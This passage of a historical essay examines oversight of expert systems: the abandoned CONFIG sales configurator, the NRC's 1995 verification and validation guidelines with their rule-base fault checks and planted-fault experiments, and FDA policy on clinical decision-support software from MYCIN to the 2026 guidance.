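| 1982 | 1982–86 | $43.9 million | Prototype, with complaints from sales |
| 1985 | 1985–89 | $55.7 million | Linked to quotations, but slower than working without it |
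| 1987 | 1987–91 | at least $41.1 million | Still not popular with the sales force |

Each forecast started a new five-year period, so the predicted gains were always in the future. The project did not enter the official budget review until 1992, and until then nobody had to explain why the gains forecast earlier had not appeared.

Usage figures would have shown whether CONFIG was worth its cost. Keil (2019), in *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects*, charts CONFIG's share of system quotations over 17 fiscal quarters, on a scale that stops at 5%. The 1982 forecast put costs at $10.4 million and implies gains of at most about $54 million in present value. If the forecast assumed that every quotation would go through CONFIG, the project needed about a fifth of them to break even, and at 5% the gains would have been under $3 million.

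People inside the company knew this. Managers surveyed the sales force, and when the answers were negative, one of the leaders sometimes asked them to survey the same people again. One executive wrote memos to three vice presidents but could not stop the project. In 1992, after one leader had died and the other had left, a new vice president ended it, concluding that the company was "spending a lot of money on something that nobody really wants."

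Keil attributes the delay to emotional attachment, rivalry between sales and manufacturing, loose management controls, and the habit of treating the project as research. These causes are not peculiar to AI, and he estimates that 30–40% of all computing projects go on in a similar way. His remedies include announcing in advance the point at which funding will stop, and having someone with no stake in the project's survival evaluate it. CompuSys did neither, so its ability to stop CONFIG depended on who happened to be in charge.

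CONFIG also shows why Gill's managerial causes should be treated with some care. In a telephone survey it would probably count as a program that users did not accept, but they had a good reason not to. MIT Sloan Management Review's *If We Build It, They Will Come* describes an expert system for sales representatives at a computer company, apparently CONFIG, as an example of improving one step in a process and making the whole process worse. That is an error in the system's design, even if every configuration it produced was correct.

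### Abandonment as a form of control

The sales representatives' behaviour supports a more favourable reading of Gill's numbers. They tried the program, compared it with their usual method, and went on quoting prices without it. If the same thing happened across the market, the disappearance of two-thirds of the systems in five years was a sign that control was working, since outdated rules do no harm if nobody consults them. Users could tell when a program was no help, and the organization could do the job without it. Both abilities are part of oversight capacity, and companies used them constantly, without an audit department or a regulator.

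Much advice at the time treated users' reluctance as an obstacle. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, were concerned, among other things, with shaping users' attitudes and expectations. At CompuSys, overcoming the sales force's reluctance to use the system would have slowed their work.

This reading has a problem, though, because control should remove bad systems and keep good ones, and Gill found that technical and economic failure did not explain which systems were abandoned. If that is right, companies abandoned many programs that worked, and presumably kept some for reasons that had little to do with their quality. The case for abandonment as control is strongest if Gill's respondents were wrong about the causes, and "priorities changed" often meant that the program wasn't good enough. CONFIG suggests that this happened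 at least sometimes, but one case can't show how often.

Abandoning expert systems also did little to help an organization oversee the next system. Gill notes that major companies reduced or ended their commitment to expert systems. When a company closed its AI group, it avoided dependence on these systems but lost the people who had learned to test a rule base and challenge its conclusions.

This kind of control worked only while a program was easy to drop. Many early systems stood alone on a separate machine, and staff had to retype the data. Nurminen and colleagues advise developers to build the expert part into a larger system, and every program in their study except MATIAS followed that pattern. The advice is sensible for making a program last, but following it takes away users' option of ignoring the program. CompuSys's representatives could produce a quotation without CONFIG, but a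 clerk cannot pay a claim without the rules built into the payment system.

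## How the US nuclear regulator planned to test expert systems

CompuSys's sales representatives tried CONFIG, found that it didn't help, and went back to their old method. Finding a program's faults through use does little harm when it prepares price quotations, but could be disastrous when it advises reactor operators during an emergency. The nuclear industry therefore tried to settle how to test such programs before it came to depend on them.

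The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, paid for the work jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity companies' research body. Engineers at a contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), did the work and published it in eight volumes in March 1995 as *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, which the NRC filed as NUREG/CR-6316.

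According to EPRI's edition of the *Guidelines* manual, the sponsors worried that errors in digital systems could cause safety problems or keep plants from running. The NRC's *Task HF5 Man Machine Interface Local Control Stations*, an entry in its register of safety issues, describes work planned by 1985 on new control room technology, including automation and AI. NRC staff thought their guidance was adequate for current plants but not for this new technology, and they wanted to develop the expertise to judge it.

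SAIC tested its methods on two real expert systems, which it called A and B. System A helped operators choose the right emergency procedure when something went wrong in a boiling water reactor. The NRC itself used System B in its emergency operations center to show the safety team whether a troubled plant's critical functions were working.

### Matching the testing to the risk

SAIC began by collecting 153 methods that engineers already used to check ordinary software and comparing them with a list of 52 types of defect. According to the summary volume of the *Guidelines*, these methods worked well on every part of an expert system except the rule base, which needed new methods.

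An engineer testing a system first determined how strict the testing had to be, what stage of development the system had reached, and which component to test next. The engineer used the answers to choose one of 16 packages. Each package listed techniques in the order to apply them and included criteria for measuring the results and advice on choosing reviewers.

How strict the testing was depended on how complex the system was and how much harm an error could do, with Class 1 the strictest and Class 3 the mildest. In their volume on test scenarios, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller write that a program that infers a pump's performance from its vibration needs fewer scenarios than one that predicts how the pump and its pipes would behave in an accident.

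This scheme is sensible because it uses scarce experts' time where a mistake would be worst. It was weakest for Class 1, the top class. To find out how much testing was normal, SAIC gathered details of 39 validations of nuclear software, but almost all of that software was Class 2. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that they had less information about Class 1 and are less confident in their advice on it.

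### Four faults in the benefit rules

The new techniques for rule bases search the rules for logical faults without running the program. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, describes four kinds of fault: redundancy, conflict, circularity and deficiency. Ana's benefits program is small enough to show all four. Suppose a careless colleague of the knowledge engineer deletes Rule 2, which lets people who are looking for more work pass the work test, and adds three rules:

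- Rule 5: If the claimant works under 35 hours a week, and regularly cares for a severely disabled person, and is over 60, then the claimant meets the work test.
- Rule 6: If the claimant is a full-time student, then the claimant does not meet the work test.
- Rule 7: If the claimant is entitled to the allowance, then the claimant is in need.

Rule 5 is redundant because it repeats Rule 3 and adds an age condition, so anybody who passes Rule 5 has already passed Rule 3. A checking program finds such rules by comparing those with the same conclusion and looking for one whose conditions include all the conditions of another. The redundancy does no harm until the law changes. If the limit drops to 30 hours and a maintainer corrects only Rule 3, a carer of 61 who works 32 hours will still pass under Rule 5.

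Rule 6 contradicts Rule 3. The checking program looks for rules with opposite conclusions, then works out whether one claimant could satisfy both sets of conditions. A full-time student could work ten hours a week and care for a disabled parent, so the program reports the pair. In daily use, nobody would notice the contradiction if the engine worked backwards, because it would stop as soon as Rule 3 succeeded and the student would get the money. An engine working forwards would conclude that the student both meets and does not meet the test. The program cannot settle which rule should take precedence, because that is a question about the law.

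Rule 7 is circular. The colleague probably meant that people already receiving the allowance need not prove their need again. The checking program treats each rule as an arrow from its conditions to its conclusion and looks for any path that returns to its start. Rule 1 leads from need to entitlement, and Rule 7 leads back. In Ana's case, Rule 4 fails because her household has $350, so the engine tries Rule 7. That rule requires entitlement, which in turn requires need. Unless the engine has a guard against repeating itself, it loops, and the clerk gets a frozen screen instead of a refusal.

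Deleting Rule 2 leaves a deficiency, meaning a valid input that no rule uses. To find it, the checking program takes a list of the facts on the claim form and crosses off each one that appears in a rule, which leaves "looking for more work". But the list depends on what the engineer knows. If the engineer had never heard of the concession for carers, the form would have no question about caring, Rule 3 would not exist, and the check would find nothing missing.

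### Why a rule base can pass and still be wrong

Now suppose the colleague repairs all four faults but swaps two digits in Rule 4, making the limit $520 instead of $250. Like the misheard "household", this mistake passes every check, because the correct figure is neither in the other rules nor on the form.

Finding this mistake requires cases with known answers, and one approach is to test every possible case. Ana's program depends on six yes-or-no facts: whether the claimant is 16 or over, lives in the country, works under 35 hours, is looking for more work and is a carer, and whether the household's income is below the limit. These make 64 combinations. At ten minutes each, a benefits officer could work out the right answers in about 11 hours.

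Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. With 20 facts there are 1,048,576, or about a century of one officer's work. With 60 there are more than a billion billion, and a computer testing a million a second would need over 36,000 years, even if somebody could supply the right answers. Preece notes that exhaustive testing is seldom possible for systems of industrial size.

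Even the 64 cases might miss the swapped digits, because only a household with an income from $250 to just under $520 exposes the error. A tester who uses $190 for "below the limit" and $600 for "above" will get the right answer every time.

So the choice of cases matters more than their number. One approach is to choose cases that together use every rule. Ana's program needs only two, a claimant looking for more work and one caring for a parent, both on low incomes. But the program would correctly accept both under either limit, so they would not reveal the mistake. A better approach here is to test just below and above each number in the rules, say at $249 and $251. That would reveal the mistake at once, provided the tester took the numbers from the law and not from the program.

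The right answers also have to come from people who work independently of the program, and Gonzalez and Jantke propose a formal method for this. They look for the smallest set of inputs that covers the subject, then compare the program's answers with those of human experts. The comparison is modelled on the Turing test, so a judge does not know which answers come from a machine. They then correct the rules and repeat the process. When the experts disagree, the case has usually exposed a vague word such as "regularly".

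The nuclear guidelines relied on validation scenarios for much of the testing. These are realistic situations that engineers run on the finished system. Mirsky and colleagues rank the scenarios by how close they are to a real plant. Measurements from operating reactors come first, followed by results from experimental facilities, textbook solutions, the output of other trusted software, and the accidents that regulations require companies to analyse. After a small change to a program, testers first rerun some of the old cases to see whether anything else has changed.

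For System A, this method called for at least 12 to 20 scenarios. Six came from real events, including a partial failure of the emergency shutdown at Browns Ferry Unit 3 and a loss of outside power at Vermont Yankee. Elsewhere in the industry, the number of test cases ranged from 2 to 3,860 but was mostly between 10 and 70, a range that includes the 50 orders Digital used to test XCON.

Tests of this size give limited assurance. If the scenarios were a random sample and a system passed all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Engineers deliberately pick difficult scenarios, so a pass is stronger evidence than this figure suggests, but nobody can say how much stronger. Mirsky and colleagues found no standard for the number or type of scenarios, and their own method worked only when an experienced nuclear engineer made the final choice.

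### How many planted faults people found

Unusually for the time, SAIC also tested whether its techniques worked. According to the *Guidelines* volume on the experiment, 20 people took part over three days. They came from three nuclear utilities, the NRC's training center, the University of Maryland, SAIC and another contractor. The researchers planted faults in the two expert systems, and ten people worked on each. In each group, five searched for the faults by hand, using the best manual methods available, and the other five also had the results of checking tools. One tool, VERITE, was real and looked for logical faults like those in Ana's program. The researchers simulated the other, MetaCheck, which also drew on engineering information about the systems.

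Preece reports that people with tools found almost twice as many faults, in 18% less time, with half as many false alarms. Those using VERITE found 59% of the planted faults and those using MetaCheck found 69%, which implies that people without tools found about a third.

The comparison is convincing, though with five people in each group the exact percentages could easily have been different. It is more worrying that the participants missed about a third of the faults, even though they were trained, knew there were faults to find, and used the tools the researchers had selected as the best. The better of the two tools also did not yet exist as a working program.

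SAIC did not compare the tools with test cases, but two university experiments did:

| Experiment | Program | Technique | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | 41 rules, chip manufacturing | Simple logical checker | 19–38% |
| University of Minnesota | 41 rules, chip manufacturing | Test cases based on what the program should do | 62–92% |
| SAIC | Two nuclear expert systems | People with logical checking tools | 59–69% |
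| University of Savoie | 207 rules, satellite batteries | Two logical checkers and a testing tool together | about 62–85% |

In the Minnesota results, as Preece reports them, test cases appear far better than logical checks, but the program was small enough to test exhaustively. The checker could also compare only two rules at a time, so it would have missed a circular chain of three or more rules.

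The Savoie experiment is more informative because it used a real program built for the European Space Agency. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, report that different people made three faulty copies of the program, each with about 25 plausible mistakes. Together, the three tools found roughly 16 of 26 faults in one copy, 22 of 26 in another and 17 of 25 in the third. Each tool found faults that the others missed. Interpreting the results took about two hours per copy for one logical checker and half a day for the other, compared with two days for the test cases.

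The tools handled wrong numbers worst. Neither logical checker could detect them, for the same reason that no logical checker could detect the $520 in Rule 4, and the testing tool did not try values on either side of a limit.

These results also make the tools look better than they would in practice. Preece and colleagues had no access to the program's experts, so they compared each faulty copy's answers with those of the correct original. An organization testing a new system has no correct original to compare it with. None of the experiments covered faults that arise after release, when something around a working program changes.

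### The guidelines after 1995

It is unclear whether any company ever used the finished guidelines to approve a system for a plant. A version of System A ran at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan, but Mirsky and colleagues cite a 1990 paper for its verification and validation, five years before the guidelines came out. SAIC worked on an earlier, generic version. The exercise tested the methods and was not part of a decision about whether to use the two systems. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* lists all eight volumes among its references, which shows that the agency kept them available but not that anyone applied them.

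Preece and colleagues found in the late 1990s that the checking tools had also failed to gain wide use among developers, partly because there was so little evidence that they worked. By 2001 Preece could find only five studies of how well any of the techniques performed.

Meanwhile, the NRC's plan to build expertise in its own staff had changed direction. In 1993 the agency merged its separate work on advanced control room technology, which had included AI, into a broader programme on interface design. The review guidance that followed in 1994 was about alarm systems. That may have been a reasonable use of money if few expert systems were on their way into control rooms. But people learn to test such systems by testing them, and a three-day experiment provides little practice.

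Nearly all of the 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations during 2026, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that Atomic Canyon launched in August. EPRI, which had paid for half of the 1995 project, was one of the organizations that collaborated on NIVA, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026).

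The NRC also uses AI in its own work. Its deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, credits the technology with shortening reviews while the agency tests how far automated tools can improve its work (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). This gives NRC staff experience as users of AI, as System B once did, but using office tools probably builds only part of the skill needed to review a program that advises reactor operators.

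The capacity that the NRC bought in the 1990s seems to survive mainly in documents, some of which are still useful. The three classes of strictness would apply to any software. So would the scenarios, because, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, they test what a system does regardless of how it was built. SAIC also said that the guidelines covered neural networks, arguing that much of any AI system is ordinary code. That argument fails for a large language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The four logical checks would have no rules to compare, so testing would depend on the scenarios and on an engineer able to choose them. For an AI system that advised operators in an emergency, presumably Class 1, the engineer would be relying on the part of the guidelines in which SAIC had the least confidence.

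## Medical expert systems and the US Food and Drug Administration, 1987 to 2026

Unlike the NRC, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, proposed in 1987 to leave most medical expert systems alone, as long as a competent person could step in before the program's advice affected a patient. How safe that was depended on how good the advice was and what doctors would do with it. Stanford researchers had already measured the quality of advice from MYCIN, their program for treating infections.

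### MYCIN's blinded test

MYCIN's developers tested its advice three times. In each of the first two tests, specialists approved about 75% of its recommendations for 15 patients with blood infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the developers' book about the project, explains why this figure was hard to interpret. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. The developers also had no score from human experts to compare it with.

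In the third test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

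| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
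| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member, and a different set of ten patients could easily have reversed that order. It never missed a treatable infection, but ten successes in ten cases are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The test does support the more modest claim that MYCIN's advice on hard cases of meningitis was about as good as that of Stanford's own specialists, which was remarkable for 1979.

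The raters still rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions and about 45% of the faculty's. In the three cases where MYCIN did not win majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the raters preferred a combination of drugs. Leading specialists disagreed about which advice was wrong, so a doctor checking the program would not always have had a clear standard.

Nobody in the test had to decide whether to follow MYCIN's advice. Yu and colleagues thought the system would be most valuable to doctors with limited experience of infectious disease. The closest to them in the table are the resident and the student, whose own prescriptions the raters mostly rejected. Such doctors had the most to gain from MYCIN but were the least able to recognize a bad answer.

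### Why no hospital used it

The developers never put MYCIN into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, gives their reasons. Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's doctors were also leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in building something new.

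*Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a much later workshop report, attributes the end of the work to legal concerns as well as the slow data entry. Yu and colleagues did list legal implications among the questions still open in 1979. But the developers, who probably knew best why they had stopped, did not include the law in their own list of reasons.

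Their next program, ONCOCIN, suggests that they had identified the problem correctly. It advised on chemotherapy and replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in by hand. ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes per patient. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981, and they could accept or change its recommendation.

Work on MYCIN's rules ended in late 1978. Over the next five years, a new group of antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not include them. A doctor who consulted it in 1983 would have received a clear explanation, but the advice would have been outdated.

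### "Competent human intervention"

Since 1976, US law has divided medical devices into three classes by risk. The maker of a device in the middle class normally has to show the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the riskiest devices need a fuller approval. *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021), a history of the subject by the law firm Mintz, describes how the agency also applied these rules to software, although Congress had written them with hardware in mind. The law defines a device partly by its purpose, which includes diagnosing and treating disease, so a program like MYCIN seems to qualify.

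The FDA's draft policy of September 1987 exempted expert systems and similar decision aids if they left room for "competent human intervention" before they had any effect on a patient's health. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) quotes the passage.

The draft treated expert systems that advise doctors like medical textbooks, because they are closer to textbooks than to machines that act directly on patients. A textbook can contain dangerous mistakes, but it reaches the patient only through a doctor who has read other books and can see the patient. The FDA does not approve textbooks, and it has long left alone software that stores and retrieves information as a library does. By contrast, defective software in the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients fatal overdoses, and nobody could inspect the dose before it reached them.

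This assumes that the doctor will notice when the advice is wrong. "Competent" presumably meant competent in medicine, but a good general physician may be unable to judge advice about a rare form of meningitis, which is why that physician would ask for it. US device law also depends largely on the manufacturer's intended use, so a developer who intended doctors to check the program's answers did not have to show that they did.

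MYCIN would have fitted the exemption well, because its WHY and HOW commands let a doctor check the advice before acting on it. Its developers cared a great deal about this, and the physicians they surveyed around 1980 rated an advice-giving program's ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement.

### A draft that never became a policy

Nine years later, an official told an FDA workshop on computer-aided diagnosis that the agency still had no final software policy, and that applying every device rule to every program would be unworkable. (The workshop was probably the one announced in FDA's *Medical Devices; Review of Computer-Aided Diagnostic Software Devices; Notice of Public Workshop* (1995) for January 1996.) The agency placed the diagnostic programs under discussion at the high-risk end of the range, so exempting them was not an option. It wanted to know what evidence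 it should ask for.

Advice programs were harder to classify. Tom Shope, an FDA official, acknowledged in MD+DI's *Roadblocks on the Medical Superhighway?* that the agency needed to decide how to regulate stand-alone decision support. The FDA organized a public workshop with the National Library of Medicine for 3 and 4 September 1996, which Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996) describes as an attempt to clear up confusion about the requirements. Charles Furfine of the FDA hoped the workshop would produce ways to gauge the risk of software, after which the agency could write regulations. "Ideally, this could be done in a year," he said in Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996), but he acknowledged that it might take much longer.

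The prospect of regulation alarmed people in health informatics. *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software*, from a newsletter for hospital staff, reports that health care organizations quickly formed a coalition, partly out of fear that regulation would delay computerized patient records. Randolph Miller, a Vanderbilt University professor and a leading advocate of the coalition's position, said he knew of no significant incident in which medical software had hurt patients. He can't have meant software inside machines, given the Therac-25 radiation overdoses. He may have been right about stand-alone programs, but the lack of known incidents was weak evidence of safety because no one had to report harm from a program that didn't count as a device.

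The coalition, which included the American Medical Informatics Association and the American Nurses Association, offered an alternative in *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997). It proposed that hospitals run their own software oversight committees, much like the committees that review experiments on people at research hospitals. Developers would adopt a code of good business practice. The FDA would exempt most clinical software and concentrate on high-risk programs that left little opportunity for competent human intervention.

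Members of a local committee would have known which wards used a program and which laboratory supplied its data, and could have had it switched off the same afternoon. But they would have been hard to find. If each of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals had needed just one half-time specialist, the scheme would have required the equivalent of 3,000 full-time specialists, many of them checking the same products. Small hospitals had the least chance of hiring one. The committees were also voluntary, and the threat of federal regulation that had prompted the proposal soon faded. Much later, some large institutions built something similar, such as the review board for medical software that the Mayo Clinic set up in 2022.

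The FDA eventually gave up on a general policy. Mintz quotes the agency's explanation that the use of software in medicine had grown "exponentially" while the products became more varied and complex. The agency continued to review software inside devices. Its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (1998) tied the depth of review to the severity of the injury a fault could cause, either directly or indirectly, such as through wrong information that led to a misdiagnosis. This approach closely resembles the NRC's three classes of strictness. The guidance also had an appendix entry on expert systems. The agency therefore had a method for examining expert systems, but used it only on those it counted as devices.

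### Four conditions in a statute

Congress settled part of the question on 13 December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Software for clinical decision support, meaning alerts or recommendations about a patient, is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's analysis, lists in full. In simpler words:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
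2. It displays or analyses medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so avoid relying primarily on it.

The fourth condition is a stricter version of the 1987 draft's requirement that a competent person be able to intervene. Under the Act, that person must also be able to see why the program gave its advice. A program that gave MYCIN's answers without its WHY and HOW explanations could have passed in 1987 but would fail now.

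The FDA then had to decide what the conditions meant in practice. In 2019 it proposed a grid, described in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, that combined the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the program's information. The grid also took account of whether doctors or patients would use the program. The final guidance of 2022 was stricter than many developers had expected. The FDA read the third condition as covering only software that offered a list of options, so a program that gave one specific answer, or a risk score for a particular disease, was a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the disclosures the agency seemed to want under the fourth condition were virtually impossible to provide.

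On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced this guidance without asking for public comment. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the change as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) kept the same legal basis and the same four conditions.

### One risk score under both readings

One of the FDA's own examples from 2026 is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Suppose a doctor enters these details for a 61-year-old smoker, and the screen shows a risk of 22% over the next ten years. (The patient and the figure are invented.)

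The program probably meets the first condition, since one blood pressure reading taken in a clinic is not a continuous signal and the BNP result is a finished number from a laboratory. It meets the second, because doctors discuss weight and smoking with patients every day. Meeting the fourth depends on whether the maker describes the inputs and the method well enough for the doctor to follow them.

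In 2022 the program failed the third condition because 22% is a risk score for a specific disease, so the maker needed the FDA's permission before selling it. The maker could avoid this by replacing the number with a list of options, such as "consider a statin, consider help with stopping smoking, consider further tests". According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), industry critics complained that the rule made developers build an artificial choice into tools even when clinical guidelines clearly favoured one option. The critics had a point, because a doctor can compare 22% with a published formula, but a list of sensible options contains almost nothing that could turn out to be wrong.

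In 2026 the maker can sell the same program, with the number on the screen, without prior review. The FDA announced that it would use "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not apply the device rules to certain products even though they may legally be devices. It did not decide that a risk score meets the third condition. The same policy covers software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Cooley says such software can fall outside the definition of a device, but Gonzalez and Newberger describe the change as a decision not to enforce, and so does Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Their reading fits the text better, because the agency kept its position that a specific output or directive fails the condition. If something goes wrong, the FDA can therefore withdraw its discretion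 without having to argue that it had misread the statute.

Small changes to the program put it back under regulation:

| Version of the program | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP | Device, needs review before sale | FDA does not enforce the device rules |
| The same, plus genetic variants with no established relevance | Device | Device |
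| The same, but predicting an event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |

The last row reflects the FDA's view that a doctor who has to act at once cannot properly review the basis for the advice. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency has not defined the boundary between 24 hours and "future", so the maker of a program that predicts risk over 30 days would have to guess. Covington notes that the rule for single recommendations also leaves a gap, since the FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate.

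MYCIN, the program that best suited the 1987 exemption, would almost certainly be a regulated device under the 2026 guidance, because the agency now takes into account whether the doctor has time to consider the program's advice. Bacterial meningitis can kill within a day, so a doctor would need to act on MYCIN's advice immediately.

### Time, skill and information

A doctor who can review the basis for a program's recommendation is a safeguard only if the doctor has the time to review it, the skill to judge it, and enough information about how the program reached its answer, and any one of these can be missing when the others are present.

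Doctors can run out of time to check recommendations even when no single decision is urgent. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and gets three recommendations for each would need two hours a day to check them at two minutes apiece. The FDA's 24-hour rule addresses urgent cases, but it doesn't help a busy doctor whose decisions could in principle wait until next week. No agency can tell from a product's label how busy the clinics using it will be.

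Reviewing a program's advice takes more skill than it may seem, because a reviewer can also reject good advice. Suppose a program is right in 90% of cases, and that a doctor who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one, while a doctor who rejects a right answer always ends up with a wrong one. Out of 1,000 cases, the program gets 100 wrong. A doctor who catches half of those prevents 50 errors. But if the doctor also rejects 6% of the 900 correct answers, that adds 54 errors, leaving patients slightly worse off than without the review. For the review to reduce errors, the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the program is right 98% of the time, the doctor has to be more than 49 times as likely.

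Real cases are less stark, since a doctor who rejects the program's answer often chooses one almost as good. Still, the calculation shows that human review can be worth a great deal when a strong doctor reviews a poor program, and very little when a weak doctor reviews a good one. The resident and the student in MYCIN's test are closer to the second case. The exemption does not distinguish between them and the specialists.

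Of the exemption's conditions, the one on information is the one developers control most directly. Thorogood and colleagues argue that opaque algorithms undermine the exemption, because a professional cannot independently check reasoning that nobody can display. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation* gives the example of NarxCare, which produces proprietary scores of patients' risk from opioid drugs. NarxCare has bypassed review before sale, although clinicians may be unable to examine the basis of its scores. According to the article, there are a growing number of reports of patients denied pain treatment because of such scores. These reports cannot show how often the scores are wrong, but they suggest that some doctors treat a score as a decision.

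The 2026 guidance loosened the information requirement too. A developer may now summarize the general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most important information first. This could improve checking, because a busy doctor is more likely to read a short summary than a technical appendix. But it also lets a company withhold the details. A doctor who knows only the general approach can judge whether the method sounds reasonable, but not whether it has gone wrong for a particular patient.

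Some relevant information would not appear in any explanation of the software's advice. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* (Prictor, 2022) describes a US government settlement with Practice Fusion, a supplier of decision-support software, which had taken kickbacks from a drug company meant to increase opioid prescribing. A doctor could compare the software's advice with the patient's notes and with clinical guidelines, but could not find out that a drug company had paid to influence it. Prosecutors did deal with the case under the law on kickbacks, but only after the software had been in doctors' offices.

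Automation bias affects even doctors who have the time, skill and information. Critics of the exemption see this bias as the basic flaw in the 1987 argument, because a doctor who has it is not an independent check. The FDA partly agrees. In 2026 it moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth condition, where the degree of automation and the urgency of the decision now help determine whether a doctor can really review the advice.

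Industry lawyers think the agency overstates this concern. The law firm Cooley complains that the FDA still supports it with only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were common, and that physicians routinely make urgent decisions. The first complaint is fair, because a rule that determines which medical products need review should rest on evidence about medicine. The second is weaker, because acting quickly is a different skill from noticing, in a hurry, that a usually reliable program has made a mistake. MYCIN's early evaluators seem to have been biased against the program, but they were experts judging something new. A doctor who has seen a program give good advice every day for two years has more reason to trust it, and may also have lost some of the skill needed to check it.

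### Whether the FDA could have reviewed it all

Defenders of the exemption reply that the FDA could never have examined all this software, and they are probably right. Miller and Gardner argued in 1997 that the agency's budget limited how many systems it could regulate effectively. Mintz explains that a change to a reviewed device can also require a new submission. That requirement suits hardware, which changes slowly, much better than software. If a medical rule base had changed as fast as XCON's, where half the rules were altered each year, its maker would have spent much of the year waiting for permission to correct it. Doctors would meanwhile have used the older rules, which can be dangerous too, as MYCIN's missing antibiotics show.

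A broader definition is legally possible. In 2017 the European Union's highest court held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device, even though doctors use it when they prescribe. Regulators would still need enough staff to examine the programs that a broader definition covers.

This reply wrongly assumes that a regulator can only examine products before sale. In December 1995, John Sotos suggested a cheaper scheme to an email list on AI in medicine. Sotos (1995), *FDA & medical software*, proposed that every medical program carry a label rating how thoroughly it had been tested. The FDA would give any product a rating of zero, meaning no formal evaluation, on request. A company could earn a higher rating by submitting a study, and critical software such as pacemaker controllers would still need approval. Because companies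 would have to register every program to get its label, the FDA could also collect reports of harm.

Sotos asked whether a company that changed 40% of its rules between versions should lose a rating that had cost millions of dollars to earn, but he had no answer. Large companies could also afford studies sooner than small ones. But a doctor who saw a zero on the screen would have learned something useful that the exemption never required anyone to disclose. There was also reason to think that testing was patchy. The FDA's study of recalls from 1983 to 1991 attributed over 90% of software-related device failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before production. The FDA supervised those manufacturers, and it is hard to see why developers it did not supervise would have tested more carefully.

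### What the agency kept and what it gave up

The exemption let the FDA concentrate its reviewers on software that could hurt people directly, and it still has staff who can assess a program's risks and ask for the right evidence. If it had also had to review every drug-interaction checker in the 1990s, it might well have reviewed both kinds of software badly. The four conditions are also a better test than the three words from 1987, because they make developers think about what a doctor needs to see.

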